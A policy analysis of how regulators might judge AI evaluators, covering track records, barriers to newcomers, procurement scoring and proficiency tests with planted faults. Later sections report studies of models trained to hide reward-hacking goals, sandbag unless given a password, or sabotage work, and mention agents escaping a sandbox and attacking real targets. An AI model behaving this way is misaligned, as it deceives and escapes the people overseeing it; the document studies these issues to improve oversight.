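Models change so quickly that even a confirmed result soon loses much of its value. A test that worked on a model released in spring may fail on one released in autumn, because the newer model may hide its abilities better or find every question easy. METR published its time-horizon method in March 2025. The following January, METR (2026) released a new version with more tasks and new infrastructure, revised many of its estimates, and said it expected to change its protocols again. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the latest models' results by up to 20%.

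By then METR's tasks were also becoming too easy for the best models. There were only about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours on the full set and about seven without the tasks that were already public. METR suspected that the difference was mostly noise from using so few tasks. An official who had carefully checked METR's early estimates would have learned something about its staff, but little about how well the method worked a year later.

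Outside the frontier companies, evaluators often build a new test for each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a car maker worried that its AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her team had to create one. She said she helps clients define what good performance means "a hundred percent of the time". Two such jobs may have almost nothing in common except the people who did them.

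The assessed company also chooses much of the work that makes up an evaluator's record. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, says that developers may bring in outside assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. That is sensible engineering, but it lets a developer that is worried about one model ask outsiders to examine another. The developer could also ask them only to confirm that its own staff carried out their tests properly, which the report lists as one of the main uses of outside assessment. And it could decline to rehire evaluators who found too many problems, which might leave lenient evaluators with the longest records.

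### What experience does for inspectors

Researchers in older fields have studied whether experience makes inspectors better, with mixed results. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so their results do not simply reflect some teams being sent to worse factories.

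Teams with a longer-serving member reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Managers of auditors told the researchers that auditors learn techniques through experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present during the visit. Training in auditing skills also helped. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, compared with an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Graduate degrees made no significant difference.

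Other factors mattered about as much. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones. These differences arose within a single company, so a client could not have predicted from the company's reputation which kind of audit it would get.

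The study counts reported violations, which are only a proxy for accuracy because an experienced auditor may see a trivial breach and reasonably leave it out. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoids this weakness by matching Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of American medical-device factories with later product recalls over seven years. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

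FDA inspection results predicted recalls, but they became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning to the same plant. For the same inspection result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The FDA may have sent some investigators back to plants that already worried it, which would explain part of the increase. The study still recommended rotating investigators, and INFORMS reported that this could prevent about 100 recalls a year.

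A rule that rewards comparable engagements favors evaluators who have already worked with the same developer, which may make them less independent. The most comparable experience for testing a new OpenAI model is having tested the previous one, and with so few frontier developers, evaluators will keep going back to the same companies. Familiarity with a developer's systems does save time, which matters when an evaluator has only a few days. A regulator could preserve some familiarity and some independence by accepting experience at one developer as a qualification to assess another.

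Experience may not improve accuracy if nobody tells the inspectors when they are wrong. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested Australian passport officers who averaged more than eight years in the job. In one test, 30 officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. The officers did no better than students at matching pairs of photographs, and those with longer service were no more accurate than recent recruits. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a further study at the Australian Passport Office, also found no link between accuracy and years of employment, though it tested only 31 staff.

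White and colleagues suggest that the officers did not improve because they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. Even so, a few officers got every answer right while others scored below 70%, and the researchers recommended selecting staff for ability. AI evaluators are probably like the passport officers when they clear a model, because they seldom find out that they were wrong. But when they attack a system, they see at once whether the attack worked. Experience in red teaming is therefore likely to be worth more than the same number of years spent writing reports that clear models.

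### What a record does establish

Two or three assessments can be enough to show whether an evaluator meets its deadlines, keeps proper logs and stays within the access it was given. Clients can also say whether it protected their secrets, although they may not know about a leak. A newcomer has no such history, however skilled its founders are, and BSA's demand for a record is reasonable for these qualities.

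A record can also show candour about limits. METR published its own modelling mistake along with a list of other choices that could change its results, most of which would have lowered the newest models' estimates. A post it published earlier in the year (METR, 2026) left open whether one Claude model's real time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and gave error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction, wider for the newest models. An evaluator that publishes its mistakes and uncertainty, when a more confident number would get more attention, will probably be honest with a regulator too. This candour does not prove that METR's estimates are right.

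Accidents can be informative in the same way. On 28 July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later published an account. A regulator can learn more about an organisation's security from such an account than from a blank incident log, which might only mean that nobody was looking for incidents.

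For compliance audits, past work may also be good evidence of competence. PCAST accepts that experience can qualify a surgeon to judge whether another surgeon acted properly, even though experience cannot establish how often a measurement is wrong. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework is closer to that kind of judgement, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities is closer to measurement. The evidence for a compliance audit is also in documents that a second auditor can read, so an official in Illinois could check a sample of an auditor's old files to see what the auditor had missed.

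A bad record is usually more informative than a good one. If an evaluator has altered a finding at a client's request, or claimed to have run tests that it never ran, that single case may justify refusing it, because it shows how the evaluator behaves under pressure. Officials can screen out such firms without requiring every applicant to have a long history. But they would also need to ask about the founders' conduct at previous firms, because an evaluator with a bad record could otherwise close and reopen under a new name.

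## How requiring a record affects newcomers

A minimum-experience rule like the one BSA wants would keep out some bad evaluators. It would also keep out every new one for a while, including the good ones. In the worst case they would stay out forever, for the following reasons:

1. An evaluator needs a record of past work to get recognition.
2. Only certain work counts towards the record.
3. Only recognised evaluators get that work.

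The three statements are rarely all true at once. If they were, no newcomer could ever enter, and the field would be limited to the evaluators recognized at the start.

### Does the circle close?

Newcomers are completely shut out only where a law reserves the work for recognised bodies and also requires those bodies to have done the same kind of work before. None of the American or European texts on AI evaluators clearly does both. The FRONTIER Act would reserve some work for licensed evaluators without requiring past evaluations. California may require past work but reserves nothing, so a newcomer could build a record there before seeking recognition. The old rules for rating agencies came closer to doing both.

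Officials could still make the requirement circular later without meaning to. For example, if the Commerce Department's rules for the FRONTIER Act asked applicants for two years of comparable assessments, and counted only assessments by licensed evaluators as comparable, a newcomer could qualify only by working as a subcontractor to a firm that already had a licence.

The effect on newcomers therefore depends largely on which work counts toward a record. If tests of released models count, a university group could have published results to cite within months, because anyone can pay for access to those models. If only tests of unreleased models count, developers decide who gets a record, because they control access. An official might well choose the narrower rule, since testing before release looks most like the work accredited evaluators would do under the law.

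Evaluators can get work today without official recognition, and METR, Apollo and Transluce built their reputations that way. But they started when developers had few other evaluators to choose from, and METR and Transluce had donors. A firm that opens in 2027 will have to compete with them for the same few days of access. Developers will be legally free to try the new firm, but they may not think it worth the trouble.

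### Who pays for the first job

Economists have studied this reluctance in hiring. An employer who takes on an untested worker spends time explaining the job and risks getting poor work. If the worker turns out to be good and everyone can see it, other employers will compete to hire them, so the first employer spends the time and takes the risk but gets only part of the benefit. The worker might be willing to pay for the chance, but usually can't. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) argued that employers therefore hire too few beginners, and tested the idea directly.

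She ran the experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She advertised a data-entry job of up to ten hours, and 3,767 people willing to work for $3 an hour or less applied. She hired 952 of them at random and used the rest as a comparison group. She gave the people she hired a public rating from one to five, based on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions. Half could get only a bland comment saying "It was a pleasure working with" them. The other half got a detailed comment on their performance if they scored at least four.

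Among people who had never had a job on oDesk, 12% of those the researcher did not hire found one in the next two months, and they earned $10 on average. Among those she hired and gave a bland review, 30% found further work, and average earnings rose to $27. Being hired and given a bland review made no significant difference to people with previous jobs, presumably because employers already knew something about them. But a detailed review did help experienced workers, who earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those with a bland one.

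The workers Pallais hired became more likely than the comparison group to get other jobs in the week after their ratings appeared, so the improvement did not come from being hired. For more than a week before that, other employers could see that she had hired them but not how she had rated them. In the week they were working for her, they were no more likely than the comparison group to get other jobs. Detailed reviews also hurt some people. Among highly rated workers, disclosing that someone had missed the deadline cut later earnings by about $35, while disclosing that someone had met it raised them by about $24.

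An AI evaluator that tests a model under a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position as those workers were before their ratings appeared. Others may know that a developer hired it, but not whether it did well. If the government wanted to help newcomers by giving them a first job, it would probably also have to publish a judgement of their work, which would leave some of them worse off.

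Many of Pallais's hires did badly. About 18% never logged any time or returned a file, and 30% of those who returned one got more than a third of the cells wrong. Even so, she estimated that the experiment was worth more to the marketplace than it cost. On her most cautious assumptions, the gain over six months was a little over $2,700, even though nobody had any use for the data the workers typed. Average wages fell in the kinds of job that the experiment affected most, which established workers may not have welcomed. This may be one reason to discount incumbents' warnings about the dangers of letting newcomers in.

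The trial is good evidence that competent people can go without work only because nobody has checked them, but weaker evidence that a government should give newcomers their first jobs in AI evaluation. Pallais could measure how many errors each worker had made, and she spent about $17 on each. Officials rarely know the right answer to an evaluation of a frontier model, and a careless evaluator could do far more damage than a careless typist. Money is also less of an obstacle for some newcomers than it was on oDesk. Donors let METR work for developers without charging them, which is close to paying for the chance to prove itself, but a small group without donors or investors cannot do this.

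### What score to give a newcomer

Regulators may want to consider past work, because rewarding it gives evaluators a reason to do good work now. If they do, they have to decide how to score an evaluator that has none. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement*, tested several ways of doing this in a laboratory in Rome with 243 participants.

Each game had three auctions in which firms competed to supply a buyer, and the lowest bid won. Two established firms could bid in all three. A newcomer could either bid in the last one or stay out and take €1. Each winner chose whether to supply high or low quality. High quality cost every firm €2, while low quality cost the established firms €1.50 and the newcomer about 13 cents.

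In one version of the game, firms received no bonus for past quality. In the other three, an established firm that had supplied high quality in one auction received double its bid if it won the next. These three versions differed only in the bonus for the newcomer, which had no past quality to reward.

| Bonus for past quality | Newcomer's bonus if it won | Newcomers who entered | High quality, all auctions | Average cost to the buyer |
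|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61% | 11% | €1.90 |
| 100% of the bid | None, like a firm with a poor record | 42% | 51% | €2.08 |
| 100% of the bid | 50% | 69% | 48% | €1.98 |
| 100% of the bid | 100%, like a firm with a good record | 67% | 49% | €2.14 |

Rewarding past quality made high quality more than four times as common, whichever bonus the newcomer got. Fewer newcomers entered when the rules treated them like firms with a poor record, but the drop was not statistically significant, partly because only 42 people played this version. The increases in entry in the last two rows were significant once the researchers accounted for how long people had been playing. The middle bonus looks best overall, since the buyer paid only slightly more than with no reward.

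These results do not show that the newcomers did good work. The researchers gave the newcomer lower costs only for supplying low quality. The game also ended after the auction that the newcomer could join, so it had no future reward to protect, and in every version fewer than one in five winners of that auction supplied high quality. A regulator can infer that its scoring rule affects whether newcomers apply, but it would need some other reason to expect careful work from them.

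Governments have disagreed about whether public buyers should consider bidders' track records. Butler and colleagues describe how the EU, with minor exceptions, long banned buyers from comparing them, because its officials thought buyers would use them to favour local firms. The United States requires agencies to consider past performance, and some senators worried that this kept small and new businesses out. In response, congressional auditors examined dozens of purchases in 2011 and found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. That could mean the rule rarely hurts newcomers, or that newcomers had stopped bidding. Butler and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though the auditors reached no clear conclusion.

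### The neutral rating

Under section 15.305 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal government's purchasing rulebook, officials may not rate a bidder without a record either favourably or unfavourably on past performance. Congress put the same rule into a statute, quoted on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. Under the same section, officials should also consider the relevant records of predecessor companies, key staff and major subcontractors, so a firm founded by former METR researchers might count as having a record.

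Suppose an agency buying an evaluation of an AI model gives up to 40 points for methods and staff, 30 for price and 30 for past performance. (According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*, agencies choose the weights themselves.) An established firm bids $1.25 million and gets 30 points for methods and staff, 24 for price and 27 for past performance, a total of 81. A newcomer bids $1 million and gets 34 points for methods and staff and 30 for price, a total of 64 before the agency considers its missing record.

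| What the agency does about the missing record | Newcomer's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it no points out of 30 | 64 | Established firm, with 81 |
| Gives it half marks, 15 out of 30 | 79 | Established firm, with 81 |
| Ignores past performance for the newcomer and scales its other points up to 100 | 91 | Newcomer |

Giving no points clearly breaks the rule, because it treats an unknown firm like one with a terrible record. The other two approaches, half marks and scaling up, sound neutral but produce different winners. With half marks, the established firm keeps a 12-point lead for its record. Scaling up is generous to the newcomer, because it assumes the newcomer's record would have been as good as its proposal. Writing a good proposal is easier than doing a good evaluation, so half marks are the safer choice.

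In practice, officials often compare bids in words and decide whether a better record is worth the extra $250,000. Under the neutral rule, they can decide that it is, but they can't drop a newcomer from the shortlist just for having no record. A ruling quoted on Wifcon held that an agency had improperly excluded a company called Xtreme solely because of its neutral rating. Xtreme had offered the lowest price and appeared to have a higher overall rating than one of the shortlisted firms.

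Newcomers do best in contests where the cheapest acceptable bid wins. Officials can't mark a missing record as unacceptable, so a newcomer with the lowest price wins if the rest of its bid is acceptable. But these contests are badly suited to buying evaluations because they give no credit for better work. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), defence officials may not use them to buy auditing services and should avoid them for cybersecurity and other knowledge-based services.

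The government is rewriting these rules. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (2025), a memo from GSA, which does much of the government's buying, explains that the new text moves section 15.305 and substantially revises it. GSA has used the new version since November 2025 and the defence department since March 2026. The neutral rule is also in a statute, so revising the regulation alone would not abolish it.

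A regulator of AI evaluators could borrow the neutral-rating rule, but its effect would depend on whether places are limited. If every evaluator that meets the criteria is recognized, officials would judge a newcomer with a neutral rating on the other criteria. If officials must rank applicants for a few places, as in Connecticut, that newcomer could still lose to an evaluator with a long client list.

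### Who would be shut out

Former METR or Apollo staff could probably find a way around a record requirement, but others would find it much harder. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025. It distinguishes deciding what to test and how to score it from controlling the resources a test needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models.

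African researchers led the design of eight of the 12 projects, but they also controlled the infrastructure in only two of these, Sunbird AI's speech-recognition work in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project that relied on volunteers. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. The link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But the projects also faced practical obstacles. All 12 ran on time-limited resources, such as research grants or free credits from AI companies, and none documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones.

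If a regulator counted only tests of unreleased models, none of these projects would help its team qualify. Requiring past work to meet AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, would cause a similar problem, because none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of the standard's minimum conditions for the African participants. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all, so the requirement would shut out many universities in rich countries too.

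Joint projects also raise the problem of deciding whose record they belong to. In July 2025 the international network of government AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and according to the published reports, the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks. Of the four other institutes that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's ran no models. An official who asked "which models have you tested?" would give Kenya's institute little credit for work that required a good understanding of how people use AI to commit fraud in Kenya.

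Poverty doesn't fully explain why Kenya did not run models in any of the network's three published exercises, because Canada did not either. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, so it would be unfair to blame the lead institutes.

### What a small field loses

Automated scoring in the 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues can't show that this happened because speakers of those languages had too little control over the scoring. But speakers are most likely to notice when a scorer has mistaken a harmful answer for a harmless one. If a regulator recognised only the bodies that usually run the tests, it could end up with evaluators who are excellent in English but miss dangers in other languages.

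A small field also makes mistakes harder to find. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, expect private evaluators to matter most where the work needs flexibility or where several independent groups should repeat it. If three recognised evaluators all use the same method, their agreement is little evidence that the method works. A fourth group with a different approach may be worth having even if it is wrong more often, because officials can investigate where its results differ from the others.

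Regulators would also find it harder to punish a bad evaluator. If only three firms can do legally required work, removing one could leave developers waiting months for an assessment, and officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. Adding evaluators carries a risk too, because AI developers could shop for a lenient one. In credit ratings, Fitch's growth seems to have made other agencies more generous. But that is mainly a reason to limit the developer's choice of evaluator, which is easier when there are enough evaluators to choose from.

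### When exclusion may be right

Errors in some tests could be so harmful that a regulator might reasonably accept all these losses. If an evaluator could wrongly clear a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, preventing that error matters more than being fair to start-ups. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes, which found that governments, or assessors they appoint, tend to do more of the work where risks are high and the information is sensitive. They argue that publicly accountable bodies should play a bigger role when both AI companies and outside evaluators have other incentives. They also warn against overstating the need for security clearances, since much of the work of developing biological tests does not involve classified information.

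The risk of catastrophe is a strong argument for requiring a record, but it may justify a stricter requirement than its supporters want. If a wrong assessment does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, letting an evaluator do the work is worthwhile only if it is wrong less than 1% of the time. No evaluator of frontier models has done nearly enough assessments to show an error rate that low, so the argument would exclude METR as well as a new firm. It supports government testing, or having several evaluators check the same model, much better than it supports requiring five or ten past jobs.

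The effect of excluding a newcomer also depends on who does the work instead. If an experienced evaluator does it, exclusion may well make people safer. But under the EU's Code of Practice, and under the FRONTIER Act if it passed, a high bar for evaluators can mean that nobody outside the company examines the model. That is probably worse than an examination by a competent newcomer, unless the newcomer's report would give the public false confidence.

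Excluding newcomers is easiest to defend where the test itself could cause harm, as when an agent broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July. A newcomer whose work involves unreleased models, live hacking tools and the risk of stolen keys should have to show that it can contain them before it starts. A team that checks whether a released chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili poses much less risk, and a regulator would have little reason to reject it for lack of past clients.

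## Testing competence directly

A regulator that does not want to depend on an evaluator's past clients can assess what the evaluator can do now. It can check documents and staff qualifications, inspect the evaluator's security, set it a proficiency test, and watch it carry out a real assessment. The later steps cost more, so it makes sense to weed out weak applicants with the earlier ones.

### Documents, staff and security

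Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already checks the documents, staff and security of penetration testers, who attack a customer's computer systems with permission to find weaknesses, through a scheme called CHECK. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets the entry requirements. Every member of a testing team needs a professional title in security testing and a security clearance, and team leaders need a more senior title. The company must hold a current cybersecurity certificate for every system it uses to store information about customers' tests. Team leaders also need a track record of satisfactory work with customers, which they can bring to a new company.

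A regulator of AI evaluators could copy most of this. The main gap is the professional titles, since the British consortium is still working out which skills an AI assurer needs. Until such titles exist, officials would have to read CVs and interview people, which is feasible while there are few applicants. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that recognising bodies should for now assess what they can verify, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management, with requirements scaled to the applicant's size. A small evaluator might submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of setting up a compliance team.

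Documents are weaker evidence of security, because an evaluator can write an excellent policy on isolating dangerous tests and then set up its sandbox badly. Nobody noticed July's escape from OpenAI's sandbox for days, and OpenAI presumably has far more security staff than any specialist evaluator. A regulator could run a harmless exercise in which it puts a capable agent in the applicant's sandbox, gives the agent a target outside, and times how long the staff take to notice if it gets out. The applicant would not need to have had any clients.

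### CREST's accreditation

For one kind of AI testing, a scheme that judges current ability already exists. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched an accreditation called Security Testing of AI on 25 August 2026. It is for companies that test the security of systems built on generative AI, such as a customer-service chatbot. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses applicants on:

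- their technical expertise and the competence of their testers
- their testing methods and tools
- their governance and quality controls
- their process for identifying risks specific to AI
- the evidence they use to support their conclusions

Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds that companies that are not CREST members can apply. Neither account mentions a minimum number of past AI tests, so a new firm with good security testers has a reasonable chance of accreditation.

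The tests have to cover the whole system, including the data sources it reads, its memory, the tools it can use, and other systems that act on its output. This seems right because a well-behaved model can still leak customer records if a developer has connected it carelessly to a database, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the system will read.

Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with one that CREST opened in July. That one covers how security companies use AI in their own work, and a company can use AI responsibly without knowing how to attack an AI system. Simpson (2026), announcing the July accreditation for CREST, wrote that more than 50 members had already started the process.

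CREST's August scheme would not help a regulator much with frontier models, because it concerns the security of business systems. SecureBio would have to qualify in penetration testing, which has little to do with pathogens. Neither account of the launch describes a practical test on systems whose flaws CREST already knows, though CREST may well include one. Without such a test, assessors would be judging an applicant's description of its own methods.

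### Proficiency tests in laboratories

Laboratories have long used such tests. A test provider sends the same or similar samples to several laboratories and compares their results with criteria set in advance. The standard for these providers is ISO/IEC 17043. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), calls the provider's answer for each sample the "assigned value". Participants can be inspectors as well as laboratories. A sample can be an object, an image, a data set or "other information", so an AI model would qualify as a sample.

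Much of the standard concerns the provider's competence. The provider must be impartial and must document where each assigned value came from and how uncertain it is. It may take advice from experts, but it may not hire another organisation to design the test, grade the participants or approve the reports. A regulator without technical staff therefore couldn't run a test to this standard by hiring a consultant to do those tasks.

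Participants usually know they are being tested, which tends to make them look more competent than they are. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared tests do not resemble a forensic laboratory's routine cases, that researchers have found them too easy, and that analysts may behave differently during them. In a national study from 1977, laboratories received both declared samples and samples disguised as routine submissions. They made more errors on the disguised ones, including both misses and false alarms, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

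The Houston Forensic Science Center, described by Hundl and colleagues, has mixed blind tests into its routine work since 2015. A quality division separate from the testing sections prepares them. For a drink-driving case, its staff buy vials of blood with a known alcohol level, remove the supplier's labels and put the vials in the kit that the Houston police use. They invent a driver with a name from a fake-name website and a plausible Texas licence number. The laboratory passes if the range it reports includes the known level. From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised 51 as tests.

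Some of Houston's tests have no guaranteed answer. For example, a staff member may handle a crowbar without leaving a usable fingerprint. If the analyst finds none, the case passes as long as the analyst used the right techniques in the right order. Tests of AI evaluators will sometimes need to be graded in a similar way, because a good team can do everything sensible and still fail to bring out an ability that a model is hiding.

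### Models with planted faults

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built an AI version of a proficiency test at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, then trained it to resist revealing that aim. The aim was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from the system that grades a model's answers in training, whether or not the answers are good. Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

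A team that knows the answer cannot take the test again, so Anthropic next gave the same model to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that a system pooling many agents' findings did so in 42%. Success depended largely on access to interpretability tools, which reveal something of what is happening inside the model, and to a tool for searching its training data. An evaluator who can only chat with a model has neither. A regulator using a test like this would have to give all applicants the same access, or it would partly be measuring who had better tools. A pass with full access would also be weaker evidence of how well an evaluator would do in four days with only a chat window.

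Researchers have since run several more tests with planted faults. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by Britain's AISI with outside partners. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless, but the team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to work out which models were sandbagging, and then 80 more with permission to train them.

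The investigators misjudged most of the models, though they did a little better once they could train them. Their first-round mistakes included accusing harmless models of sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, set an easier test. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and added two harmless versions. The auditor was a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. After an automated agent had put each model through about 2,100 test conversations, the researcher had two hours to judge all five models and got every one right.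 The agent's summaries and scores identified only one saboteur, because only a few of the thousands of conversations were incriminating.

Tossing a coin for each model would give five right answers about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the auditor had some skill. It gives little indication of how often the auditor would succeed on harder cases.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest collection. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four ways, which made 56 models. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

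The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Interpretability tools did less well and made the agent worse on some models, which complicates the lesson from the hidden-objectives experiment. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51% of behaviours in the easiest type of model and 22% in the hardest. A regulator could therefore make the same evaluator look good or bad by changing how it made the test.

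### What 17 out of 20 shows

Suppose a regulator gives an evaluator 20 models, each with a different planted fault, and the evaluator finds 17. Its score is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate, the share it would find over many similar tests, runs from about 62% to 97%. An evaluator with a true rate of 62% would find 17 or more in only about one test in 40, and one with a true rate of 97% would find 17 or fewer about as rarely. Finding 85 of 100 faults would narrow the interval to about 76% to 91%.

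Small differences between applicants mean little. If a newcomer finds 17 faults and an established firm finds 14, the firm's range is about 46% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the newcomer's. An official ranking the two should probably treat them as tied.

The same arithmetic shows what would happen if the regulator made 17 the pass mark:

| True detection rate | Chance of finding at least 17 of 20 |
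|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 95% | 98% |

A good evaluator that finds nine faults in ten would still fail about one time in eight, so the regulator should allow a second attempt with new models. But retakes also help weak evaluators. One that finds seven faults in ten would have a 29% chance of passing within three attempts.

The test also needs some models without faults, because an evaluator could score 20 out of 20 by declaring every model dangerous. If it wrongly flags three of 20 models without faults, its true rate of false alarms is probably between about 3% and 38%.

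Like past assessments, the planted faults have to be independent of one another. If the regulator plants 20 faults with the same training method, an evaluator that has learnt to spot traces of that method may find them all even if it can't find any other kind of fault.

The investigators in AISI's test had 32 working hours per model in the first round. At that rate, testing an evaluator on 40 models (20 faulty and 20 clean) would take four people eight weeks, which a start-up could hardly afford without help. Treutlein's auditor, who had an automated agent's results, took less than half an hour per model. A regulator could use many easy cases to estimate the detection rate and add a few hard ones to see how the evaluator works. Even at 32 hours per model, the test would be much quicker than waiting six years for an evaluator to complete 59 assessments, and officials would know which models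 were faulty.

### A skilled evaluator with an unsound method

An evaluator can carry out a test perfectly and still reach a wrong conclusion if the test does not measure the danger. Suppose it gives a model a multiple-choice exam in virology, marks every answer correctly and reports a low score. If the exam is a poor guide to whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory, the score is accurate but falsely reassuring. Bitemark examiners had the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider the method's validity as well as the evaluator's competence.

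*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how hard it can be to detect an unsound method from reported results. The researchers examined their own audits, in which they altered safety benchmarks to test whether they measured what they were supposed to. They found that implementation details missing from the reported numbers could produce an audit's conclusion by themselves. When they applied a six-point check to all of their results, none counted as confirmed. They used only two models and five benchmarks, so the study doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it is a good reason for a regulator to ask for an evaluator's code and logs as well as its reports.

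Regulators in older fields ask for evidence about the method itself. In the United States, the FDA calls for data showing that a test used on a drug suits its purpose. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance covers the computer models that predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. Analysts can check these models against experiments.

For AI, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that research and measurement institutes run such studies. Evaluators would have to justify their choice of method for each question, and officials would decide whether the justification was adequate. Evaluators would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. California could add this disclosure rule to its application form now at almost no cost.

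An evaluator's skill is hard to measure separately from the validity of its methods. ISO/IEC notes that studies of how well a method performs normally need laboratories that have already shown their competence, but officials usually judge a laboratory's competence by whether it gets the right result with a method they trust. In frontier AI, neither the evaluators' competence nor the validity of their methods is established. Testing evaluators on planted faults can avoid this problem because the tester knows the answer whatever method the evaluator chooses. If one of six evaluators misses a fault, the cause is probably its skill, but if all six miss it, the cause is more likely the methods they share.

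The investigators in AISI's sandbagging test seem to have lost because the available methods were poor. After the test, both teams worked together on techniques the investigators had not tried, and Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of these would have won the game. A regulator that refused to recognise the investigators because of their score would have blamed them for a gap in the whole field. The useful response would be to stop accepting, from anyone, certain kinds of evidence that a model is not hiding its abilities.

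### Watching a real assessment

A proficiency test doesn't involve a client who wants a particular answer, so it can't show how an evaluator handles one. In a witnessed assessment, an official watches the evaluator deal with such a client, much as UKAS assessors watch certifiers at work.

The CHECK standard for penetration testers suggests what an official could look for when watching an AI evaluator work. Testers must agree a realistic amount of time with the customer. If the customer asks for a test that the tester knows is inappropriate, the tester must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the tester must record the advice and the customer's decision in the report. An official could see whether an AI evaluator accepts four days for a job that needs 20, whether it asks for logs that the developer hasn't offered, and whether it softens a finding after a call with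 the client. Testers' contracts must also give NCSC the right to a copy of the report. With a similar rule for AI evaluators, an official could compare the final report with what they observed.

Being observed during a real assessment is the hardest step for a newcomer. Frontier developers may refuse to let an official watch tests of an unreleased model, and they have little reason to allow it for a new evaluator. Government departments could act as clients instead. For example, a tax office that uses a chatbot could have the applicant assess it while the regulator watches. That would be a fair test for an evaluator of business systems. It would be only a partial test for one that wants to work on frontier models, but it would still show how the staff handle evidence and disagreement.

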